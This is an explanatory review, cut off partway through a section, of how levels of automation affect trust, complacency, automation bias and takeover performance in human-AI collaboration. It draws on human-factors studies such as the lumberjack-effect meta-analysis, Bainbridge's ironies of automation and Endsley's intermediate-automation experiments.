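# How trust and automation bias change with the level of autonomy in human-AI collaboration

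## What autonomy, trust and automation bias mean

In human-AI collaboration, a person and a machine share a task and produce one result. The machine's level of autonomy is how much of the task it decides and carries out on its own. Some machines only give advice, some propose an action and wait for a person to approve it, and some act while a person watches. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, have compared these arrangements since the 1970s in control rooms, cockpits and drone simulators. More recently, they have done so with AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps by using other software.

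Much of this research concerns trust and automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. Researchers have not settled whether trust and automation bias change as the machine gains autonomy. It is also unclear why handing over more of a task often improves the joint result by less than the machine's extra autonomy would suggest.

Suppose an engineer looks after a factory's cooling system with the help of an agent that diagnoses faults. When the pressure in a pipe drops, the agent reads the sensors, diagnoses a stuck valve, and plans a repair that closes off that branch and starts the backup pump. The manufacturer could sell this agent in four versions, all with the same diagnostic software. The advice version shows the diagnosis and the repair on a screen, and the engineer does the rest. The consent version prepares the repair and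 carries it out once she approves. The veto version carries out the repair unless she stops or corrects it. The fourth version acts alone, and she may never learn that there was a fault.

### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on steering underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Sheridan simplified the wording in 1992. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reprints that version, which runs roughly as follows.

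| Level | What the computer does | Version of the cooling-system agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None: the engineer works alone |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Advice, as a complete list of repairs |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advice, as a short list |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice, as a single repair |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Consent |
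| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto, before the repair |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Veto, after the repair |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Alone |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | Alone |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Alone |

The steps between levels differ in kind, although the numbering makes them look equal. Between levels 2 and 4, the machine offers fewer options. Between levels 5 and 6, the engineer's silence goes from blocking an action to allowing it. Between levels 7 and 9, the machine does the same things and only her knowledge of them changes. There is no particular reason to expect each step to have the same effect on trust, or any effect.

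Experimenters usually test a few levels and name them. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) asked participants to work with four simulated drones that photographed soldiers, who had to be marked as friendly, enemy or neutral. The four conditions were manual (level 1), advice (level 4), consent (level 5) and veto (level 7). Under advice, a message gave the agent's opinion and the participant picked the category from a menu. Under consent, the menu already showed the agent's choice and the participant confirmed or changed it, so the practical difference between levels 4 and 5 was one preset menu entry. Under veto, participants could change a marking after the agent had made it, whereas a level 6 veto would have come before. "Veto" can mean either, and the difference is large when an action can't be reversed.

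A single number also doesn't show which part of the task the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the cooling system, these are reading the sensors, inferring that a valve is stuck, picking the repair, and moving the valves and pumps. Each stage can have its own level of automation. An agent might diagnose the fault by itself and leave the repair to the engineer, or the engineer might diagnose it and then trigger an automatic repair.

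Automation in an aircraft can be high for one function and low for another. Inagaki describes warning systems that filter information on their own. For example, if an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell may not sound until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet. The collision-avoidance system picks a manoeuvre and announces it ("climb, climb, climb"), but it cannot move the aircraft, and pilots may disregard it when they are sure it is wrong. Inagaki puts this system at level 4. Diagnostic programs are at level 2 or 3 if they list several possible faults with a degree of belief for each, and at level 4 if they show only the most likely one.

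Low autonomy at the last stage also has risks. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. Its pilots had responded immediately to a ground-proximity warning but forgot to retract the speed brake, which they had extended to descend. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism to retract the brake under full thrust could have prevented the crash.

Researchers compare machines across stages by their degree of automation, which depends on how many stages of a task are automated and how fully. All else being equal, a system has a higher degree of automation if it automates the same stage at a higher level, automates a later stage at the same level, or combines higher levels with later or additional stages. For the cooling system, these rules are enough to decide the first three comparisons but not the last.

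| Agent A | Agent B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Lists five possible faults | Names one fault | B is higher: same stage, higher level |
| Names one fault | Names one repair | B is higher: same level, later stage |
| Lists five possible faults | Names one fault, picks the repair and carries it out | B is higher: higher level, more stages |
| Settles the diagnosis by itself and leaves the repair to the engineer | Leaves the diagnosis to the engineer and lists five possible repairs | None |

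In the last row, agent A does more at an earlier stage, and agent B does a little at a later one. Ranking them would require knowing how much extra diagnosis equals one step towards action, and there is no unit for that comparison. The degree of automation is an ordering, so it can show that one system is more automated than another, but not by how much. This limits what it can mean to say that trust or performance rises "in proportion" to autonomy.

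AI agents fit these older scales loosely, because one request can set off hundreds of actions. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as how far its designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement, and they base their five levels on what the user does. They illustrate every level with the same agent, which can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

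At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. A collaborator divides the planned work with the agent and can take over any part of the agent's share at any moment. A consultant can no longer take over, but the agent asks for the user's preferences as it plans and carries out the work, and changes course when the user sends comments. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear, such as a missing password, or needs approval for a consequential step. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

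An approver, as Feng and colleagues define the role, is asked to approve fewer actions than someone giving consent on the older scale. Under consent, the engineer approves every repair. As an approver, she might see two requests in a night while the agent makes a hundred routine adjustments without asking her. Feng and colleagues would class an agent that has to consult her before each action as low in autonomy. So when a study reports that its participants "approved the agent's actions", it matters which actions they approved and how often the agent asked.

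Users may also misjudge the level of autonomy they are working with. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) note that "agent" still has no standard definition, and they treat autonomy as one of five separate dimensions, which also include learning and goal-directed behaviour. They describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people using agents were unsure of their own role, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. An engineer who mistakes a veto agent for a consent agent will wait to be asked for approval while the agent goes ahead without it.

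### Capability and reliability

Autonomy is how much a machine does without asking. It is not determined by capability, which is what the machine can do, or by reliability, which is how often it gets the task at hand right. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching and has only a calculator as a tool. This agent has high autonomy even though it can do little, while a far more powerful agent that keeps stopping for feedback has low autonomy. They treat the level of autonomy as a choice that developers make.

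They define autonomy by an agent's design, but the test they propose for measuring it depends at least partly on the agent's skill. The test runs an agent on tasks, first with no help and then with more and more, and assigns a level according to the least help it needs to pass. A more capable agent will need less help, so it will tend to score as more autonomous even if its developer has changed nothing about when it asks for help.

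Suppose the cooling system's agent meets 100 faults, 80 in valves and 20 in sensors, and correctly diagnoses 76 of the valve faults and 14 of the sensor faults. It gets 90 right and 10 wrong whether it advises, asks, acts subject to veto or acts alone. Its level of autonomy changes who can catch the ten mistakes, and when. An experiment that compares an adviser that is right 70 percent of the time with an autonomous agent that is right 90 percent of the time changes both accuracy and autonomy. If people trust the autonomous agent more, the experiment doesn't show which change caused it.

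### Trust and reliance

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Human-factors researchers mostly use this definition. An "agent" can be a person or any automation that acts on someone's behalf. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting the output, delegating a job or leaving a result unchecked. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching behaviour.

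Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, one link in a chain that they take from social psychology. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because the later links also depend on other factors, such as workload, the person's confidence in their own skill, and the time and effort it takes to switch the automation on. A rival tradition, which goes back to work on organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, defines trust as the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone else, which makes it an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper on the two definitions, connects them by proposing that a person weighs trust as an attitude against the perceived risk, and that this results in trust as an intention.

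This explains how the engineer can trust the agent and still check it. Suppose she rates it highly on every questionnaire, and it proposes shutting off the cooling to a furnace. If it is wrong, the furnace will crack. She goes to look at the valve because the stakes are high, even though her opinion of the agent hasn't changed.

She may also rely on the agent when she doesn't trust it. Suppose she has caught it making several bad diagnoses and thinks little of it. Then twelve alarms sound together, and she has half a minute to respond. She accepts all its suggestions because she has no time to produce her own. An observer who saw only the log would conclude that she trusted it completely. Rebensky and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a heavy workload can lead people to use automation even when their trust in it is low. Pilots have little time to check a collision-avoidance system's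 advice, because the system is designed on the assumption that they will start the manoeuvre within five seconds.

Researchers sometimes blur the distinction between trust and reliance in their measures. When Rebensky and colleagues screened their data for outliers, they measured trust by a questionnaire score and distrust by the number of pictures participants took by hand instead of leaving them to the drones. In Lee and See's terms, the number of pictures measures reliance. A participant might take pictures out of distrust, or because there was nothing else to do.

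Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's real capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. They give examples of harm from both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefit.

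A person's trust can match an agent's overall accuracy and still be poorly calibrated for particular tasks. If the cooling agent is right 90 percent of the time overall, but 95 percent on valve faults and only 70 percent on sensor faults, an engineer who expects 90 percent on every fault trusts it slightly too little on valves and far too much on sensors. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that varies between a machine's functions, and resolution for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. For an agent that does many kinds of work, a single question about how much someone trusts it may not be a very useful measure.

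### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automated process less than its reliability warrants. As a rough standard, measured in time, a check is worth making when the chance of an error, times the chance that the check finds it, times the delay the error would cause, is greater than the time the check takes. Suppose a wrong repair delays the factory by an hour, and a check finds eight errors in ten. For sensor faults, where the agent errs 30 percent of the time, a check saves a little over 14 minutes on average. For valve faults, it saves less than two and a half. If checking takes ten minutes, the engineer should check every sensor diagnosis and accept the valve diagnoses unchecked. She will then miss all four wrong valve diagnoses without having been complacent, so a missed error doesn't prove complacency unless someone has worked out how much checking was reasonable.

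*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, links complacency to divided attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The review also discusses automation bias, which earlier research had mostly treated separately. The two overlap, but complacency concerns how much a person checks, while automation bias concerns how the machine's output affects the person's own search for evidence. These definitions don't settle whether trust causes the bias.

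Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following the machine's output when it is wrong, as when the agent reports that the valve is faulty and the engineer replaces it even though the gauge beside it shows that it is fine. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it, as when she walks past a puddle from a leaking pump because no alarm sounded. The Royal Majesty's long drift looks like a large-scale omission error.

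Many such errors stem from a loss of situation awareness. A person has situation awareness when they know the current state of the task and the machine well enough to predict what comes next. If the agent makes forty adjustments by itself overnight, the engineer may no longer know which branches are running on backup pumps. If the agent then stops, she has to work that out before she can do anything else.

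The errors a person can make depend on the level of autonomy. If the agent gives one of its ten wrong diagnoses as advice, the engineer makes the wrong repair herself, in several steps, any of which might show her that the valve moves freely. If the agent needs her consent, she errs by approving the repair with one click. At level 6, where she can veto the repair, she errs by letting a countdown run out. At level 7, the wrong repair is already in place, so she has no advice to follow and can only reverse the repair or leave it uncorrected. When the agent acts alone and reports nothing, she can catch the mistake only by noticing that the pressure is still low. It is partly a matter of convention whether leaving a wrong repair in place counts as commission, because she accepted a wrong output, or as omission, because she missed a problem.

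This makes it hard to compare bias across levels. If researchers count only the times someone actively followed bad advice, the count falls to zero for a fully autonomous machine, regardless of what its supervisor thinks. If they count agreement instead, the count is likely to rise with autonomy just because agreeing takes less action. In the advice condition of the drone experiment, participants had to choose a category to agree with the agent. In the veto condition, they agreed by doing nothing, whether they had looked and were satisfied or had never looked. A fair comparison has to use the same measure at every level, such as the share of the machine's mistakes left uncorrected at the end of the task, and separately determine whether the person examined them.

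### Four positions

Researchers disagree about how a machine's autonomy affects its joint work with a person. Some hold that more autonomy improves routine performance (the joint result while the machine works correctly) but worsens failure performance (the joint result when it errs or stops). Others, drawing on experiments such as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), hold that an intermediate level works best because it relieves people of some of the work while keeping them involved enough to know what is happening. Jamieson and Skraaning are more sceptical and have argued that levels of autonomy predict little about how experienced operators behave in complex systems. A fourth position is that people should hand over more step-by-step control, because those who face a stream of approvals can start approving without checking and, as Feng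 and colleagues allow for some tasks, a person who steps in may leave the result worse than the agent alone would have.

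## The view that more autonomy helps until the machine fails

Wickens, Onnasch, Manzey and colleagues hold that a higher degree of automation improves performance when the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) made the case in five steps. First, automation helps when it works, or people wouldn't use it. Second, it can fail. Third, when it does, people often respond badly, partly because they have lost situation awareness. Fourth, both the benefit and the harm grow with the degree of automation. Fifth, displays that explain what the automation is doing can reduce the harm.

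Wickens defines failure to include both breakdowns and cases where a machine acts in ways its users don't expect, and he gives the Boeing 737 Max crashes as an example of the latter. He expects the first failure to do the most harm because it takes people completely by surprise.

More autonomy can still be better on average, despite the lumberjack effect. Suppose the factory loses 20 minutes of production when the engineer repairs a cooling fault with the agent's advice, and 12 minutes when the agent repairs it alone. When the agent breaks down and she has to do everything herself, the repair takes 60 minutes if she is used to the advice version and 180 if she is used to the autonomous version. The autonomous version then saves 8 minutes on every fault it handles and adds 120 on every fault it doesn't, so the two versions break even if the agent breaks down on one fault in sixteen. If breakdowns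 are rarer, the factory gains from autonomy on average, although each breakdown takes longer to fix. Whether the gain is worth that risk depends on whether the longer repair only delays production or also causes serious damage, such as a cracked furnace.

### From less work to a bad takeover

The proposed mechanism starts with the time that autonomy saves. When the factory switches to the autonomous version, the engineer no longer spends half the night on valves and pumps. She or her manager will fill that time with something else, such as inspecting the boilers. This is reasonable, since freeing her time was a reason to buy the agent.

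Her attention shifts as her work does, and a similar shift happens in cars. Vasta and Biondi (2025) pooled studies in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement* and found that drivers were more likely to look away from the road and take up other activities when the automation was on.

Wickens uses a model with four factors to predict where people look. People look more often at a display if it stands out, if they expect something to happen there, and if it matters to their task, and less often if it takes effort to reach. A reliable agent lowers their expectation that something will happen. The engineer has seen nothing go wrong on the cooling screen for months, so she rarely looks at it, even though it matters as much as before.

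She then loses situation awareness. She may miss a change because she wasn't looking, or notice it but not understand it because she didn't make it herself. People remember what they produce better than what they read or watch, which psychologists call the generation effect. An engineer probably remembers that a valve is closed if she closed it an hour ago, but she may have to look it up if the agent closed it.

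Rebuilding this knowledge after a breakdown takes time. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) noted that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who takes over from a failed machine has no such time to prepare. In one study of automated cars, drivers needed 15 to 25 seconds after physically taking over to return to normal driving. The delay may grow with the degree of automation. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found that people in a simulated air traffic task were slower to resolve conflicts the automation had missed if they had been using the higher degree of automation.

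Wickens and colleagues tested the argument with a simulated robotic arm of the kind astronauts operate. Participants had to move a load to a target without hitting a table or entering a forbidden zone, judging distances from three camera views. One group steered by hand without help, a second steered by hand along an orange line that marked the path, and a third had an autopilot that followed the line. They practised for several hours and then did six more trials, and the automation made no errors in either.

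On the seventh trial the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into the table, and the warning for nearby hazards failed too. The autopilot had given the fastest and most accurate results on the earlier trials, but on this one its users did worst, as measured by collisions with the table and entries into the forbidden zone. The line alone had improved routine performance over unaided steering and did little harm when it was wrong. The model of where people look accurately predicted how much the autopilot users' performance would drop, which is some evidence that attention was responsible.

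### Bainbridge's ironies

Operators can lose awareness within a single shift. Bainbridge was also concerned with a slower process, in which they lose the ability to do the job at all. She argued that designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate. These tend to be the hard tasks, and automation leaves operators with less practice for them.

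Experienced operators can bring a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. The expert also takes over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. If the output starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the equipment is at fault or they
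 misjudged a correction.

Knowledge of how the process behaves is also hard to retrieve unless people use it often. They acquire it by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would not have.

The engineer may struggle even to watch the agent and call someone if it goes wrong. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can monitor the agent instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can require operators to write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the factory installed the computer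 because it decides better or faster than a person, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

Automatic control can also hide a fault. Suppose a pipe in the cooling system has a slow leak, and the agent keeps the pressure normal by running the pump faster. The engineer sees normal pressure whenever she looks, until the pump reaches its limit and the pressure collapses. By then the leak is large, and she has had no chance to track it as it grew. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor unusual changes in their own variables.

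She did not conclude that people should go back to manual control. The machine should respond automatically when shutting down is cheap and simple, or when a failure develops within seconds and no person can react in time. In other cases, operators need practice, either on a simulator or by controlling the process by hand for part of each shift. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies as well as fixed responses. The most successful systems, which need a person least often, may therefore need the largest investment in training.

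*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of Bainbridge's argument, concludes that the ironies remain even though technology has become faster and more reliable. Most laboratory experiments are too short to test her claim that unused skills decay. Someone who uses a decision aid for two hours can lose track of the process or miss some practice, but their situation is very different from that of an operator who has barely touched the controls for five years.

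### The 2014 meta-analysis

The main statistical support for the lumberjack effect comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey. It covered 18 experiments, from fields such as aviation and process control, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Individually, some experiments showed the trade-off, some showed no effect, and others showed the best results with a medium degree of automation.

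A meta-analysis normally averages effect sizes, but few of the original papers reported them, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks instead. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions of the machine from least to most automated. They then ranked the versions by their results on each measure, giving two versions different ranks only if their results differed by a statistically significant amount. For example, if one of three versions did significantly better than the other two, and those two didn't differ significantly, the best got rank 3 and the others got 1.5 each.

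Onnasch and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of versions. A pair counts as agreeing if the more automated version scores higher on the measure, and disagreeing if it scores lower. Without ties, tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. With ties, the divisor is smaller. Tau is +1 if every step up in automation raises the score, −1 if every step lowers it, and 0 if there is no overall tendency. They computed tau for each experiment and averaged the values.

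| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | As automation increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | Better |
| Performance after a return to manual control | 9 | −.34 | Worse |
| Secondary tasks while the automation works | 8 | +.29 | Better |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −.24 | Lower |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | Lower |

The evidence that more automation improves routine performance is strong. Only one of the 16 experiments pointed the other way, and the average effect differed significantly from zero (p < .001). The evidence that it harms performance when people return to manual control is weaker. Five of the nine experiments found harm, two found no difference, and two leaned the other way, one of them only barely. The average effect was still significant (p = .03).

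The other results are weaker. The workload result was not significant by the article's threshold, and two experiments found that workload rose strongly with automation. For situation awareness, five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain, and the average effect was barely significant (p = .049). Wickens acknowledges in his talk that this effect is weak and that a correlation doesn't establish a cause.

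The meta-analysis also has a problem with how it measured awareness. Some experiments measured it directly by asking participants about the state of the system, but Onnasch and colleagues also counted commission and omission errors as signs of lost awareness. A person can follow wrong advice while knowing the state of the system, for instance because she trusts the machine more than herself. The awareness value therefore mixes awareness, the proposed cause, with errors that may have other causes.

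The method records the direction of each significant difference but not its size, so an average tau of −.34 doesn't show how much performance falls. It also gives each experiment equal weight, however many people took part. Jamieson and Skraaning say they have "lingering questions" about whether such rankings can support conclusions about the effects of automation. They also object that few of the experiments used professionals, and they did not find the pattern in their own study of nuclear plant operators.

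So the meta-analysis gives good reason to expect more autonomy to help while the machine works, and some reason to expect it to hurt when the machine fails. But it can't show whether the harm is large enough to matter, such as whether the engineer's takeover would last 65 minutes or 180 instead of 60.

### The boundary between analysis and action

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for a degree of automation beyond which people perform much worse when the automation fails. If such a threshold exists, a designer could automate up to it and get most of the benefit with little of this harm.

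They proposed that the jump comes between automating the analysis of information and automating the choice of action. In the cooling system, an agent before the jump reports a stuck valve, and one after it also picks the repair. They explain the jump by the generation effect. An engineer who chooses each repair has to think about the state of the pipes, so she will still know it if the agent stops. If the agent chooses, she can skip that thinking.

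Six of the 18 experiments compared machines on either side of this boundary. Onnasch and colleagues reported an average tau of +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return to manual control in those six, compared with +.51 and −.34 overall. They concluded that people should keep at least some part in choosing and carrying out actions if a bad takeover is a serious concern.

The −.90 is much less solid than it looks. According to the article's own table of results, only two of the six experiments measured return to manual control at all. Their values are −.82 and −1, which average −.91. Both come from the Berlin group to which Onnasch and Manzey belonged, and both used the same simulator, with engineering students as participants. The routine figure has broader support, since all six experiments contributed to it. (Their values in the table average about +.74, slightly more than the +.68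 in the text.)

The −.82 comes from Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule with one of three aids. The first diagnosed faults, the second also recommended actions, and the third also carried out the actions once the participant approved. After two hours, participants had to work without the aid. Manzey and colleagues found "some, albeit weak, indications" that those who had used the third aid did worse. The difference appeared in how long the oxygen level stayed out of range, not in how accurately or quickly participants diagnosed faults.

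Rank coding turned this weak effect into a value close to the maximum. The three aids have automation ranks 1, 2 and 3. The first two did equally well after the return to manual control and the third did worse, so their performance ranks are 2.5, 2.5 and 1. Of the three possible pairs, one is tied and two disagree:

$$\tau = \frac{0 - 2}{\sqrt{3 \times 2}} \approx -.82$$

The numbers under the square root count the pairs of groups that differ in automation (three) and in performance (two). The value would be the same whether the third group had let the oxygen drift for five extra seconds or five extra minutes.

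The other experiment compared two aids, one that diagnosed faults and one that also carried out the repairs after approval. Two aids make only one pair, so tau can only be −1, 0 or +1. The participants worked once by day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. Those with the more automated aid had much more trouble returning to manual control at night than by day, but those with the diagnostic aid did not. The evidence for this difference was borderline (p = .05 on one measure and below .09 on another), but it entered the meta-analysis as −1. The same experiment has a value of 0 for situation awareness, so the trouble returning to manual control came without the loss of awareness that is supposed to explain it.

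None of these experiments shows that performance after a failure starts to suffer at the point the meta-analysis identifies, when the machine begins recommending actions. In the experiment with three aids, the second aid recommended actions, yet its users did as well afterwards as those who had received only a diagnosis. Users did worse only when the machine had also carried out the actions. Manzey and colleagues attributed this to practice, since only the people who had kept operating the controls got better at it. The experiment with two aids skipped the intermediate step, and the robotic arm experiment went straight from a line on a screen to an autopilot, so neither can show where the problem begins.

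Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that provides some evidence for the proposed boundary. Pilots dealt with ice on a simulated aircraft, and wrong information from an automated aid did more harm when the aid also recommended a response than when it only reported where the ice was. But following a machine that is wrong is a different task from taking over from one that has stopped.

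The overall result also depends heavily on the two Berlin experiments. Without them, the other seven values for return to manual control average about −.17, and the test that Onnasch and colleagues used is no longer significant (t ≈ −1.2). The two experiments are legitimate evidence, and removing the strongest results from a small set will always weaken the overall result, but a general law of automation shouldn't depend this much on two groups of students at one simulator. The safest reading is that people who stop carrying out actions may take over less well, and that the evidence for a sharp drop when the machine starts choosing the action is poor.

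### Displays as a remedy

If lost awareness causes the bad takeovers, designers could try to restore awareness without changing the degree of automation, which Wickens calls a possible "free lunch". Lowering it would also keep people involved, but would give up part of the routine benefit. Wickens suggests transparency instead, which means explaining what the automation is doing and why, and showing the data it works from. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) similarly describes transparency as making the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities or effects directly observable. A transparent cooling agent might show which branches it has closed, which pressure readings it used to identify the valve as a possible fault, and what pressure it predicts next.

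Wickens's main evidence comes from an air traffic control study by Trapsilawati and colleagues. The 48 participants, all with experience in the field, used an aid that recommended how to keep two aircraft apart. After several blocks in which it was always right, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one of them too close to a third. Half the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes. An ordinary radar screen shows them from above, which makes climbs and descents hard to picture.

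The extra display improved routine performance a little, and performance suffered much less at the first failure. Participants who had the display also answered more questions about the traffic correctly. These are the effects the remedy is supposed to have, and because the participants were experienced, the result is more convincing than another experiment with students would be.

It is less clear that transparency about the automation was responsible. The side view gave the controllers altitude information they otherwise lacked, and it might have helped them just as much without an aid. It also improved their awareness more when the aid was always right than when it sometimes erred. The study didn't include failures of a less automated aid, so it can't show that the display removes the extra harm failures cause at a higher degree of automation. Wickens says the full experiment remains to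 be done. It would need a lower and a higher degree of automation, each with and without the display, and an unexpected failure in all four groups.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. Some reviews have associated transparency with more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or a higher workload. But Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies did not show that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect, and an average over many tasks could hide a benefit during failures. The 2014 meta-analysis found no influence of display design on the lumberjack effect, but it had too few experiments to rule one out.

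The benefit of transparency may depend on what else the machine provides and on who is using it. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that additional information improved performance only when recommendations came with it, which suggests that the information helps people judge the machine's advice. If this result extends to breakdowns, transparency is unlikely to help during them, because a machine that has stopped gives no advice to judge. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human* (2025), transparency made the use of automation more accurate only for participants with better control of their attention.

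A display also helps only if operators look at it, and automation frees their attention for other tasks. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a 2022 systematic review, describes an "automation conundrum" in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as automation becomes more reliable. Even excellent explanations from the cooling agent won't help an engineer while she is inspecting the boilers. They might still shorten her takeover once an alarm has called her back, but that is a smaller benefit than keeping her aware throughout the night.

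Bainbridge raised this difficulty in 1983, arguing that operators won't watch a screen if a computer failure is very unlikely, and that people who depend on computer displays may lose them in the emergency that requires a takeover. She also suspected that a display could be too easy to read. People remember information better if they have had to work out its meaning, so an operator who takes in the state of the plant at a glance may learn little about how the plant works. If she was right, the display that best supports quick reactions may leave the operator less prepared for a new kind of fault.

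## The view that an intermediate level of autonomy works best

If a display can't keep an idle supervisor aware of a process, a designer can give the supervisor part of the work. Endsley, Kiris and Kaber developed this idea in the 1990s, arguing that people notice and repair errors better when they take an active part in a task, and that a machine can save them much of the effort without taking over the whole task. In a 2000 talk, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley said that people perform well when they are involved and aware but not overloaded. In her view, traditional automation had dealt only with the overload.

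Researchers who hold this view describe a person who only watches a machine as "out of the loop". Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific. One engine gradually lost power, and the autopilot compensated until the autopilot failed too. The pilot had not known about the engine, and the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A pilot steering by hand would probably have felt the aircraft pull to one side.

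Missing feedback is part of the explanation, but people who watch also tend to think less actively about the process because they follow a finished diagnosis instead of working one out.

### The experiments of the 1990s

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the argument with a navigation task. Participants worked with an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend decisions. The five conditions were no help, recommendations, action after consent, action unless vetoed, and full automation. These roughly match manual work and the four versions of the cooling agent. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

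Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the automation failed. Participants lost less awareness when they kept some control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from active to passive thinking.

This supports the claim that people who do more stay more aware, but it doesn't establish that a middle level is best. The 2014 meta-analysis coded the experiment as showing that awareness and recovery both declined as automation rose, so it is equally good evidence for the lumberjack effect. The meta-analysis also recorded no effect on workload, and an intermediate level is attractive only if it saves some effort.

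Kaber and Endsley then ran a more ambitious experiment, which they summarised in 1997 and published in full as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. They devised a new ten-level scale that shows who thinks up the options, who chooses one and who carries it out. The person monitors the task alone at level 1, shares the monitoring with the computer at levels 2 to 9, and has no part in it at level 10.

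| Level | Thinks up options | Chooses | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
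| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty students played a simple game in which coloured boxes drifted towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for every box that reached the centre. They couldn't eliminate them all, so they had to decide which to deal with first. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation stopped three times and the student worked by hand for a minute. In the other two, the screen froze three times and the student answered questions about the state of the game.

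The best level depended on the measure. Students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they did all the thinking and the computer helped carry out their decisions. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer both proposed strategies, perhaps because this gave them too much to do. But they let the fewest boxes through at levels 7 and 8, where the computer did much more. Performance did not differ significantly depending on whether the student or the computer made the final choice.

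After a failure, students recovered better if they had been helping to carry out the actions. Recovery was slowest at levels 3 and 8, where they lined up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students were thinking about future boxes and did not notice that the computer had stopped. Level 3 was therefore among the best levels while the automation worked but among the worst when it failed. Students also recovered more slowly at level 3 than under full automation, so recovery did not get steadily worse as the level increased.

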